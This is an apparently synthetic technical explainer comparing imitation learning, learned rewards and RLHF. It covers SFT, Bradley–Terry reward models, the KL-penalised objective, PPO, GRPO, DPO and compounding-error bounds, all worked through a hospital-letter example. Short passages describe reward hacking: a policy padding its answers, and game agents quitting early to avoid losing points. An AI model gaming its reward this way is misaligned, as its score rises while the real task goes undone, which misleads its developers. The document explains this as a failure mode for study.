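# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: imitating demonstrations, learning a reward, and how well each generalises

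## Demonstrations, rewards and preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare examples of that behaviour, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the system is then trained to behave in ways that the network scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and other leading developers of language models have since adopted versions of it. The older method is to train a system to copy people. Most chatbots go through both kinds of training, copying first, so when a finished model handles something unfamiliar well, it is hard to tell which stage is responsible.

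### One letter, three lessons

Suppose a company wants a system that summarises letters. In one two-page letter, a hospital tells a patient that the appointment on 3 March has moved to 10 March at nine, that the patient should eat nothing after midnight and bring a list of medicines, and that the hospital has opened a new café.

A trainer can write a demonstration of a good summary: "Your appointment is now on 10 March at 9 a.m. Eat nothing after midnight and bring a list of your medicines." The demonstration provides every word of a good answer, but it doesn't indicate that the date is essential while the word order could be different.

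The trainer can instead let the system write its own summary and score the result. "Your appointment has changed and there is a new café" might earn two out of ten. By scoring, the trainer can catch mistakes that no trainer would have thought to warn against, but the score doesn't show what a summary worth nine would look like.

The trainer can also compare two of the system's summaries and pick the better one. This preference comparison gives very little information, only which summary the trainer prefers, but it is easy to make. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that in some settings people compared two clips of behaviour more easily than they scored one. They also wanted a method for tasks that people can recognise when done correctly but can't perform themselves, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body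 nothing like a human's.

### From lessons to training methods

All three lessons change the policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word. After "Your appointment is now on", a half-trained policy might give a probability of 30% to "10" and 25% to "3", the old date. Training changes these probabilities.

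A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy, from receiving the letter to writing the last word of the summary. In a video game, a rollout can run to thousands of moves, each of which changes what the player sees next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a simpler standard set-up for language models, with one prompt, one response and one reward for the whole response.

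Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to raise the probability of the expert's action in each recorded situation. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when they apply it to a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict text, mostly from the web. "Instruction tuning" usually means the same thing.

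Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the policy towards those of its own rollouts that score higher, so it needs a source of scores. Sometimes a program can provide them. The company could write one that checks whether the summary contains "10 March" and stays under forty words, and a score like this is called a verifiable reward. No such program can judge whether a summary is clear or tactful, and paying people to score every rollout would cost far too much. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that takes a letter and a summary and returns a number, on a limited set of human judgements and use it to score the rest. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives saving human effort as the reason for using a reward model. In RLHF the judgements are typically comparisons. Rewards can also be learned from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward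 that would explain an expert's behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward.

The summaries that a policy writes during RL are on-policy data, meaning training examples from the current version of the policy. Lambert notes that people who work on preference training often also use the term for text from an earlier version of the same model, such as the one produced by SFT. The strict sense matters more for generalisation, because only summaries from the current policy contain the mistakes it makes now, and a trainer's example summary contains none of them.

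Any reward, fixed or learned, only approximates what people want, so a policy can score well without doing what they want. Under the company's fixed check, the summary "10 March" earns full marks. If the people who compared summaries tended to favour longer ones, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will learn to pad. Reward hacking is when the score rises but the behaviour fails to improve or gets worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites game-playing agents that quit early to avoid losing points.

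### What it means to generalise

A policy overfits when it learns patterns in its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. If it is trained on five demonstrations that each summarise a hospital letter and begin "Your appointment", it may begin its summary of a bank statement the same way.

*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* gives an early account of the problem. In it, Pomerleau describes training ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University from camera images, to imitate a human driver. He warns of "overlearning from repetitive inputs": on a long straight stretch of road, the network would receive many nearly identical images, lose what it had learned about bends, and settle on steering straight ahead. A camera supplies thousands of images, so even plentiful demonstrations can cause this failure if they vary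 too little.

Generalisation, the opposite of this, is good performance on inputs outside the training set. Those inputs may be new examples of a familiar kind, such as an unseen hospital letter for a policy trained on hospital letters. They may also be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different source or kind of task than the training data, as a tax demand would for the same policy. A policy can handle unseen hospital letters perfectly, and so show no overfitting in the textbook sense, but still handle tax demands badly.

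Some studies of OOD performance measure the absolute score on the new kind of input, while others measure the generalisation gap, which is the score on familiar kinds minus the score on new ones. Suppose readers approve of 80% of policy A's hospital summaries (the familiar kind) and 60% of its tax summaries (the new kind), while the figures for policy B are 50% and 45%. B has a much smaller gap, 5 points against 20, but A writes better tax summaries. The absolute score matters to someone with a tax letter to read. The gap is more useful for studying whether a training method makes skill carry over to new inputs, although a policy that is equally bad at everything has a gap of zero.

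Whether RLHF appears to generalise better than SFT can depend on the measure. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. The RLHF policy beat the SFT policy on both the posts and the articles, but the two had similar generalisation gaps. Readers could therefore cite the experiment as evidence either that RLHF generalises better or that it makes no difference.

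The phrase "learned rewards generalise" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the reward still applies to a new task, or that a policy already trained on that reward does well on the new task without further training. Ng and Russell, who set out the theory of inverse reinforcement learning, held that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. For example, "short, true, and includes whatever the reader has to do" fits a tax demand as well as a hospital letter, whereas "begin with the appointment date" does not. But a reward only scores letters, so the company may have to train the policy again on tax letters to benefit from it. Testing the old policy on tax letters without further training is a harder test, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

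### Three data budgets

"Needs more data" is just as ambiguous, because these methods use different kinds of data, which take different resources to produce. An expert has to write each demonstration, while a comparison requires someone who can read two summaries and choose between them. Rollouts take computing time or, in robotics, time on a machine that wears with use. They also need inputs, but a letter used for practice doesn't need an example summary.

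| Method | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, including SFT | Yes | No | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | No | Usually |
| RL with a verifiable reward | Optional | No | Many |
| RLHF as first used in games | Optional | Yes | Many |
| RLHF as usually applied to language models | Yes, in the SFT stage | Yes | Many |

The Reddit experiment had about 120,000 posts with summaries for the copying stage and about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. Its RLHF policy started from the SFT policy, so it drew on both datasets. It therefore used about 50% more human-made items than copying alone, but no extra demonstrations. Neither figure shows how many items would have been enough. Christiano and colleagues' agents could learn with no demonstrations and with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the game or simulator,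 so they needed little human input but a lot of practice.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives bounds on how much a policy's performance in training can differ from its performance beyond training. It divides this error into three parts. The first comes from using a finite number of prompts and rollouts. The second comes from the reward model, which differs from what people actually want and must also score text unlike its training data as the policy changes. The third comes from clipping the KL regularisation that keeps the policy close to its starting point. More rollouts reduce the first error but do not correct a reward model that scores them wrongly. The natural remedy for that is better comparisons, preferably of the policy's current outputs.

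Cost can also determine what developers try. Lambert recalls that doubts about RLHF lasted longest among open research groups, which could not afford preference data at $100,000 to $1 million. RL training adds computing costs. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made verifiable rewards popular. Its RL stage took 147,000 GPU hours by Lambert's account, or roughly 5% of the total computing.

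### From ALVINN to preferences

Imitating demonstrations is the oldest of the three approaches. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau trained a van's steering network on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, each paired with the correct steering, and proposed learning from a human driver as a later step. In the follow-up paper, a person drove for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour, and the network could then drive at up to 20. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell instead asked which rewards would make an observed behaviour the best one. Many different rewards can fit the same behaviour, but in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. Kaufmann and colleagues trace learning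 from preferences to 2011, when two groups independently proposed replacing numerical rewards with qualitative judgements such as comparisons. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, made the idea work with large neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots, and from 2019 researchers applied it to language models.

### The claims at issue

This history has produced a common view of how the methods compare. It contains three claims, and each must be stated precisely before it can be tested against evidence.

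1. **Copying overfits when demonstrations are few.** Pomerleau's worry about straight roads is an early version. The claim concerns the demonstration budget alone, and a fair test has to separate new examples of a familiar kind from new kinds of task.
2. **Learned rewards generalise better, at a higher cost in data.** Lambert holds nearly this view of language models, writing that RLHF "generalizes far better across domains" than instruction tuning and costs more in computing, data and time. The extra data could be comparisons, rollouts or both, and "better" could refer to the absolute score or to the gap.
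3. **Training on preferences combines the strengths of both.** Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that feedback can refine what a policy learned by cloning and so keep it from overfitting to the demonstrations. If so, RLHF should beat SFT on unfamiliar tasks without any more demonstrations. It could also combine the weaknesses, starting from a narrow set of examples and then practising against a faulty reward.

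## How preference training combines imitation with a learned reward

Training a language model on preferences usually has three stages: supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, reward modelling on human comparisons of the fine-tuned model's answers, and reinforcement learning on prompts alone. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained OpenAI's InstructGPT this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), using about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for the first stage, 33,000 with ranked answers for the second, and 31,000 with no human labels for the third.

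Companies rarely run the sequence only once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the comparisons, the test prompts and the reward model. According to Lambert, demonstrations teach format and basic instruction-following, preferences mostly teach style and add a smaller gain in ability, and RL with verifiable rewards improves performance on tasks that a program can check. Many developers now add RL with verifiable rewards as a further stage.

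### The copying loss

Let x be a prompt, y an answer, and π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to that answer. For one demonstration, SFT minimises

SFT loss = −log π(y | x),

with natural logarithms here and below. Because the policy writes word by word, this is the sum of −log(probability) over the words of the demonstration, each given the words before it. When the half-trained policy from the hospital example gives "10" a probability of 30%, that word adds 1.20 to the loss. At 90% it would add only 0.11.

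The loss depends only on the probability of the supplied word. It would be the same whether the other 70% sat on "the", a harmless start to "the 10th of March", or on "3", the old date, which would send a patient to hospital on the wrong day.

### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). To fit that number to comparisons, developers need a rule that links rewards to choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

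P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If two summaries have rewards 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the first has a 73% chance of winning. The training loss for one comparison is

reward loss = −log σ(r of the preferred answer − r of the rejected answer).

With these rewards, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first summary and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training therefore widens the gap between the two rewards when the person chose the summary with the higher reward, and narrows it otherwise.

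The model depends only on differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. It also assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same reward function. If 73% of people prefer the first of two summaries, the fitted difference in reward is 1, whether each person is unsure or 73% firmly prefer the first and 27% firmly prefer the second.

Comparisons taken from the same ranking are also correlated. Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rank between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together in one training step prevented this. A learned reward can therefore overfit, just as a policy trained to imitate demonstrations can.

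### The KL-penalised objective

In the third stage, the policy π tries to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference policy π₀, usually the SFT model. It maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the policy's own answers. The penalty is zero when the two policies agree, and β sets its strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having it. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, which limits reward hacking. It also preserves variety, where the policy might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

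This objective has an exact solution. Both of its terms are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into

−β × average of log[π(y | x) / (π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

The denominator inside the logarithm is not yet a set of probabilities, because it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum over all answers, Z(x), gives

π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π₁). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical policies, so the best policy is π₁. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the RL stage accordingly as variational inference, meaning that it fits the policy to a target distribution.

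Suppose the hospital letter has only three possible summaries. The first mentions that the appointment has changed and that there is a café. The second gives the new date and time, and the third adds the instructions about food and medicines.

| Summary | Reference probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Date | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
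| Full | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

For β = 1, the three products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the probabilities in the table. Halving β squares the exponential factors, so the full summary's lead in probability becomes much larger.

The best policy still writes the café summary 18% of the time because the penalty for always writing the full summary outweighs the extra reward. At β = 1, always writing the full summary would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39. The unchanged SFT policy earns 0.70 with no penalty, and the mixture in the table earns 1.03 after its penalty.

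Preference training combines its two sources by multiplication, and each can limit the other. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, whatever its reward. If one answer is 10,000 times less likely than another under the reference policy, its reward must be 9.2β higher for the two to become equally likely. At β = 1, the Bradley–Terry model would assign that gap only if people preferred the rarer answer about 9,999 times in 10,000.

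### Supplied answers and the policy's own

No one can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Training approaches the optimum in small steps along a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters improves the objective fastest. For SFT, that direction is

∇ log π(y | x), for a supplied answer y,

which raises the probability of the demonstration. For RL, leaving the KL penalty aside, it is

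average of (r(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x), over the policy's own answers.

The formula follows from the identity ∇π = π × ∇ log π, which turns a sum over all answers into an average that can be estimated by sampling from the policy. The baseline b is typically the policy's expected reward. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes the estimate less noisy. The difference r − b, or an estimate of it, is called the advantage. Training makes an answer more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

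*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from DeepSeek, writes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) as a single formula in which only the source of the answers and the weight given to each one differ. SFT takes its answers from a dataset and always gives them a weight of 1, while RL samples them from the current policy and can give them negative weights.

A network computes a raw score for each of the three summaries and converts the scores into probabilities. If a trainer supplies the full summary as a demonstration, the SFT gradient is +0.8 for its raw score, −0.3 for the date summary's and −0.5 for the café summary's. SFT lowers the date summary's score only because it isn't the demonstration. The average RL gradient is +0.26 for the full summary, +0.09 for the date summary and −0.35 for the café summary, so on average RL also raises the score of the date summary, a decent answer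 that no trainer wrote down.

*DeepSeekMath* also tests methods in between. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the SFT model writes several answers, a check discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest, each with a weight of 1. On two maths benchmarks, a model with 1.3 billion parameters did better when the answers came from the current policy rather than the original SFT model. It improved further when the weights were based on a reward model's scores and could be negative for poor answers.

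### PPO and GRPO

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so developers want to take several training steps on each batch. But each step changes the policy, so the batch soon stops reflecting what the current policy would do. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for simulated robots and video games. PPO deals with this problem by limiting how far each batch can move the policy. In a language model, one round of PPO runs as follows.

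1. The current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each complete answer.
2. A further network, the critic, predicts from each partly written answer how the rest will score. Comparing these predictions with what happened gives an advantage for every word.
3. The policy takes several training steps on the batch. For each word, PPO tracks the ratio of its new probability to its probability when the batch was written. Once the ratio for a good word passes 1.2, or the ratio for a bad word drops below 0.8, the objective offers nothing for pushing it further.
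4. The critic trains on the same batch, and the updated policy writes a new one.

On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with limits on how much each update could change the policy averaged 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, mainly because of a very low score on one task. Replacing the limits with a KL penalty on each update gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74.

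Step 3 limits how much the policy changes in each round, but small changes can still add up to a large one. RLHF therefore keeps the separate KL penalty, which measures the policy's total distance from the SFT model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes giving each word its own share of the penalty and adding the reward for the whole answer at the last word. The set-up uses four networks, but only the policy and the critic change during this stage.

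The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when each answer is scored only at its last word. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the critic. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four summaries with rewards 0, 1, 1 and 2 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. GRPO keeps PPO's limits on each update.

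GRPO saves memory but gives every word in an answer the same advantage, so if a good summary has one wrong digit, that digit gets as much credit as every other word. Shen and colleagues trace some of GRPO's statistical biases to dividing by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. A group with rewards 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 gets the same advantages as the group above.

### Why imitation comes first

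RL can only reinforce what the policy already does sometimes. Suppose a pretrained model gives the café summary a probability of 0.998 and the other two 0.001 each. The full summary then has about a 6% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 64 attempts. The average RL gradient for its raw score is 0.002, while a demonstration of it produces a gradient of 0.999.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any prompt, the expected RL gradient shrinks towards zero as the spread of rewards among the policy's own answers shrinks, even if all the answers are bad. In GRPO, for example, if every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero. Three of the seven text datasets they examined contained many prompts with this problem. Raising the learning rate or making the policy's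 choices more random didn't solve it, but a short SFT stage helped.

That stage needed very little data on some of the datasets, where SFT on 1% of the prompts let RL reach 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are old, small models, so the exact figure may not carry over. Still, getting RL started requires much less from demonstrations than teaching the whole task.

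Imitation also teaches the model an output format. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), the base model did not reliably put its reasoning and final answer inside the required tags, and the scoring program could not identify which part to score without them. SFT taught the model to use the tags before RL began.

Whether the first stage also improves the final result depends on the task. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports that agents trained with and without SFT reached comparable accuracy, although some runs without it collapsed into garbled commands. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a web-browsing agent, WebSailor, that finished with far higher scores when it began with imitation. On its tasks, an untrained agent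 almost never earned a reward. About half of the papers in the survey's tables skip imitation, but *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) observes that strong reasoning systems almost always begin with some. The pattern fits Razin and colleagues' result: demonstrations matter most where the starting policy hardly ever succeeds.

### DPO: the same optimum without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy and runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

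r(x, y) = β log[π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

A policy that is optimal for some reward therefore reveals that reward, apart from the last term. The last term is the sum that no one can compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between the rewards of two answers to one prompt, so the term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the policy in training, π, for π₁ and get a loss that contains no reward model:

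DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]).

We can check this against the table of summaries. At β = 1, the full summary's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.53, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.97. The date summary's probability fell from 0.3 to 0.29, which gives a logarithm of −0.03. The difference between the two logarithms is 1, which equals the gap between the summaries' rewards and so implies the same 73% preference as before.

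Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the rejected answer higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. But the loss constrains only the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability drops further.

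DPO needs comparisons and a reference model but no rollouts during training, so it takes much less compute than PPO. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The two methods are equivalent at the optimum. Before reaching it, DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, while PPO keeps getting scores for the policy's new outputs, so the same comparisons can produce different policies.

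### Best-of-N sampling

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy any further. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. With N = 4 and the reference probabilities from the table, the probability that none of the four answers is the full summary is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The user therefore sees the full summary 59% of the time, the date summary 35% and the café summary 6%. These probabilities are close to those of the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1.

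Best-of-N sampling needs N rollouts for every answer. It can't make any answer more than N times as likely as before, so it stays close to what the policy learned by imitation. It is also a useful control for researchers. If best-of-N does well on a new kind of task, the reward model must be ranking answers sensibly there, because the policy hasn't changed. Developers can make the improvement permanent by fine-tuning the policy to imitate its own highest-scoring answers.

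### Training on demonstrations and comparisons together

In the standard pipeline, demonstrations shape the starting policy and the reward model learns only from comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, argue that this wastes data. They fit one reward to both kinds of data by maximising

α × fit to the demonstrations + fit to the comparisons.

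The fit to the comparisons is their log-probability under the Bradley–Terry model. The fit to the demonstrations is their log-probability under the best policy for the current reward, where "best" again means that the policy maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Setting α to zero recovers the separate reward-modelling and RL stages of ordinary RLHF.

Training alternates between two steps. The first uses PPO or a similar method to update the policy to increase its score under the current reward model. The second updates the reward model to raise the score of each demonstration relative to the policy's own outputs, and of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Each demonstration is therefore treated as preferred to the current policy's output, much as in inverse reinforcement learning. A simpler variant adds the SFT loss to the DPO loss and needs no reinforcement learning step.

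Li and colleagues illustrate the supposed waste with two equally good answers. Suppose 100 demonstrations split 50 to 50, while ten comparisons split 6 to 4 by chance. Ordinary RLHF at β = 1 then produces the answer that won six comparisons 60% of the time, because it multiplies the two estimates without regard to how much data lies behind each. Joint training pools all 110 items and produces that answer 56/110 of the time, or 51%. If instead ten demonstrations split 6 to 4 and 100 comparisons split evenly, the results are again 60% for RLHF and 51% for joint training. Raising β would reduce the first error, bringing RLHF to 55% at β = 2. No value of β corrects the second, because the learned rewards are equal and the policy keeps the 60% it learned from the demonstrations.

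Pooling demonstrations and preference comparisons depends on the assumption that both reflect one reward in the same way, so that experts demonstrate each answer about as often as its reward warrants. This assumption fails if an expert always writes the single best summary or writes from habit.

Li and colleagues compared joint training with RLHF on three simulated robots, giving each method 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 comparisons. Joint training performed much better, even though it started from a random policy and RLHF started from behaviour cloning. The demonstrations came from a highly trained agent and the comparisons from weaker ones, so the set-up favoured a method that uses demonstrations to learn the reward. Li and colleagues also trained chat models of 160 million and 1 billion parameters, and report large gains over RLHF and DPO across their experiments, especially when good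 comparisons were scarce. For the chat models, the reward model that graded the final answers also selected the 10,000 demonstrations, so some of any advantage there may come from fitting that reward model more closely.

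## Theory: why a copied policy can fail away from its demonstrations

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert's actions in the situations the expert met. Once the policy acts alone, its own actions determine what it meets next, so it may reach situations that no demonstration covers. For instance, a driver who stays in the middle of the lane never demonstrates how to steer back from the verge. Researchers call this mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets covariate shift. It differs from ordinary overfitting because a policy can do well on unseen recordings of the expert and still fail when it drives.

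### How one slip compounds

Suppose a task has H steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In situations drawn from the expert's own runs, the cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert's with probability ε. Over the whole task, the chance of at least one slip is at most εH. In the worst case the policy never finds its way back, so a slip can cost up to H steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

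εH × H = εH².

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that this compounding gives cloning an error bound of εH², where ε is the error rate per step and H is the number of steps in the task. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the bound would be εH. With ε = 0.001 and H = 200, the quadratic bound is 40 and the linear one is 0.2.

The bound of 40 is somewhat loose even for a policy that never recovers, because a late slip loses fewer steps than an early one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the step-by-step sum. The first slip comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. For ε = 0.001, the sum is as follows.

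| Steps (H) | Chance of any slip | Expected cost, no recovery | Quadratic bound, εH² | Linear bound, εH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.21 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 18.8 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 1,136 | 4,000 (more than the whole task) | 2 |

Going from 20 steps to 200 multiplies the expected cost by about 90, although the policy is no worse at any single step.

### DAgger: labels for the learner's own situations

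In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm that works in rounds to collect training examples missing from the original demonstrations.

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. That policy performs the task itself. For each situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken.
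3. The next policy trains on all the labels collected so far.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The guarantee depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, roughly in proportion to uH, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uεH plus a constant. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex training loss. Here ε is now the error rate of the best single policy on the situations that the successive policies reached, which may be harder than those the expert reached.

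If ε were still 0.001 and the expert could undo any slip at once, u would be 1 and the main term would be 0.2. If recovery took five steps, the main term would be 1. If recovery were impossible, as when a car has gone over a cliff, u could be as large as H, and the bound would return to 40. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) confirms that when mistakes are that hard to undo, an error in a single state can produce a quadratic loss, even though the expert labels the policy's own situations. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) notes, citing earlier work, that interactive imitation can need far fewer samples than copying recordings when recovery is easy.

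DAgger uses rollouts as well as expert time, and the expert's task is awkward. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that a human expert has to supply quick, precise controls while the machine follows its own policy rather than those controls. For example, a driver would have to turn a wheel that doesn't steer the car.

### How many demonstrations the worst case requires

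These bounds take the error rate as given, but what a developer controls is the number of demonstrations, N. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out how the loss depends on N for the best possible algorithm. They assume a finite set of |S| situations and no resemblance between them, so the expert's action in one situation gives no hint about any other. The policy can copy the expert wherever the demonstrations cover a situation. It lands in an uncovered one with probability of about |S|/N per step, and substituting this for ε gives a loss of order

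|S|H²/N.

Cloning achieves this rate when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. If the task becomes twice as long, keeping the loss the same takes four times as many demonstrations. Each demonstration is also twice as long, so the expert has to demonstrate eight times as many steps.

The same limit applies when the learner may query the expert throughout N practice episodes. In a situation that none of those episodes reached, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads, so it has to guess. Rajaraman and colleagues build a problem in which such guesses lose reward and the learner can't recover. This is consistent with DAgger's linear bound, which requires a small u and takes ε as given, however many queries are needed to achieve it.

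They also found that in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that the quadratic bound can't be improved, cloning copies the expert perfectly after one demonstration. The example therefore proves that a policy with error rate ε can lose as much as the bound allows, but not that cloning would produce such a policy.

Knowing how the world responds to each action does help. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that a learner with this knowledge can reduce the factor H² to H^1.5, and that no algorithm does better in general when there are three or more situations. For 200 steps, the factor becomes about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. The algorithm copies the expert in situations it has seen, and elsewhere chooses actions that bring the situations it visits closer to the expert's. Practice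 in a simulator gives approximately the same knowledge, and adversarial imitation relies on it. Such practice can therefore replace some demonstrations, even without any reward from people.

### When length carries no extra penalty

A policy that learns a separate rule for every situation and every step is an extreme case. A neural network uses the same parameters throughout, and Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that cloning can then avoid the penalty for length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result. Let Π be the set of policies that the network can represent and n the number of demonstrations. If the expert's policy belongs to Π, and training minimises the logarithmic loss used in SFT, then with probability 1 − δ

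D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

D is the Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole sequences. If a complete sequence earns a score between 0 and 1, the learner's average score is at most D below the expert's. The sequence length H doesn't appear in this bound.

When the expert gives exactly one answer to each prompt, D² is at least as large as the chance that the learner departs from that answer anywhere. For a toy set of a million policies, with δ = 0.01 and 10,000 demonstrations, the chance of any departure is at most 0.37%, whether the answer has 20 words or 2,000. If every departure ruined all 200 steps of a task, the expected loss would be at most 0.74 steps. This bound grows linearly with H, not quadratically.

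The two theories are compatible. The quadratic bound holds ε fixed as the task gets longer, but a longer demonstration also contains more examples of the same rule. If doubling the number of steps halves the error at each step, εH² grows only in proportion to H. In Rajaraman and colleagues' setting, each step can have its own rule, so log|Π| grows with H and the bound becomes quadratic again.

The weak point is the assumption that the network can represent the expert, which fails when, for example, a small model imitates a much larger one. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the squared distance can then grow in proportion to length, even though Π contains a good policy. If the best policy has a squared distance of 0.001, next-word training on 200-word answers may produce a policy with a squared distance of about 0.2. Every method that adds up a separate loss for each word has this limitation.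 The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this growth, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of language models and under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can come close to eliminating it.

### Continuous actions

All of this theory assumes that a policy can match the expert's action exactly, as it can with words or chess moves. But with a steering angle, a copy that is off by even a hundredth of a degree counts as an error, so ε is 1 and the bounds are useless.

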